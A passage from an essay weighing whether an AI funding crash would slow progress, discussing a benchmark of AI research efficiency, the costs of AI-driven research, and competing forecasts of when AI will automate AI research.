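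Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab that couldn't afford a larger pretraining run might still improve its models considerably, although reinforcement learning needs computing power too.

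In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked more directly at the amount of computing that research needs. They gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The model being tested chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

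Their main measure is:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

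This could help a lab that had lost funding, because experiments use so much of its computing. If experiments took nine-tenths of a $5 billion research budget and the lab needed only half as many, it would save $2.25 billion. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware, not how well a researcher could manage with fewer chips. Nobody knows whether the result carries over to experiments that occupy thousands of chips at once.

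Other results from the same test are less encouraging. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. None of the 540 solutions, nor about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. Real research also often lacks a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

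Some discoveries may require expensive training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab that could afford only small runs might discard the technique as useless. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely to slow AI-driven research much, based on his guess about how AI companies measure progress.

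AI-driven research is also expensive. Over the summer of 2026, the OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day each to over $7,000. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $1.75 million per researcher.

### Whether rapid progress makes past booms a poor guide

In every past boom, including the railway boom, people had to improve the technology, and investors had to keep paying them. If AI can do the research that improves it, an AI crash might interrupt progress for much less time than earlier crashes did, or not at all.

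In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said this was the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better, because a lab can test whether an idea improves training and doesn't need a new theory to explain why.

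He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation of that finding in a LessWrong comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off increase a year later. If so, the acceleration is only weak evidence that AI can keep speeding up its own development.

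In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

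Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He also thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up, but that the shortage could plausibly become a serious obstacle later.

Erdil's timeline leaves plenty of time for a sequence like the dot-com one. The fourteen years from 2026 to 2040 are almost as long as the fifteen the Nasdaq took to regain its peak. Companies could fail, survivors could buy their data centres, and offices could slowly reorganise before AI was able to do most jobs. If progress needs more and more chips, a crash could push that date back. Erdil still expects fast progress, including AI in 2027 that can beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and robots that year that fold laundry at about human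 speed.

If Patel's timeline is right, past booms are a much less useful comparison. Factories took about four decades to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, and AI that surpassed every expert by 2030 would leave no time for such a slow change. Today's language models might fall out of use because their successors had replaced them, and the claim that integration will be gradual would probably be false.

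If Patel is right, the date of a crash would matter a great deal. Labs need money to reach the stage at which AI can take over the research, so a funding collapse in 2027 might delay that stage by years, while one in 2029 might come too late to make much difference.
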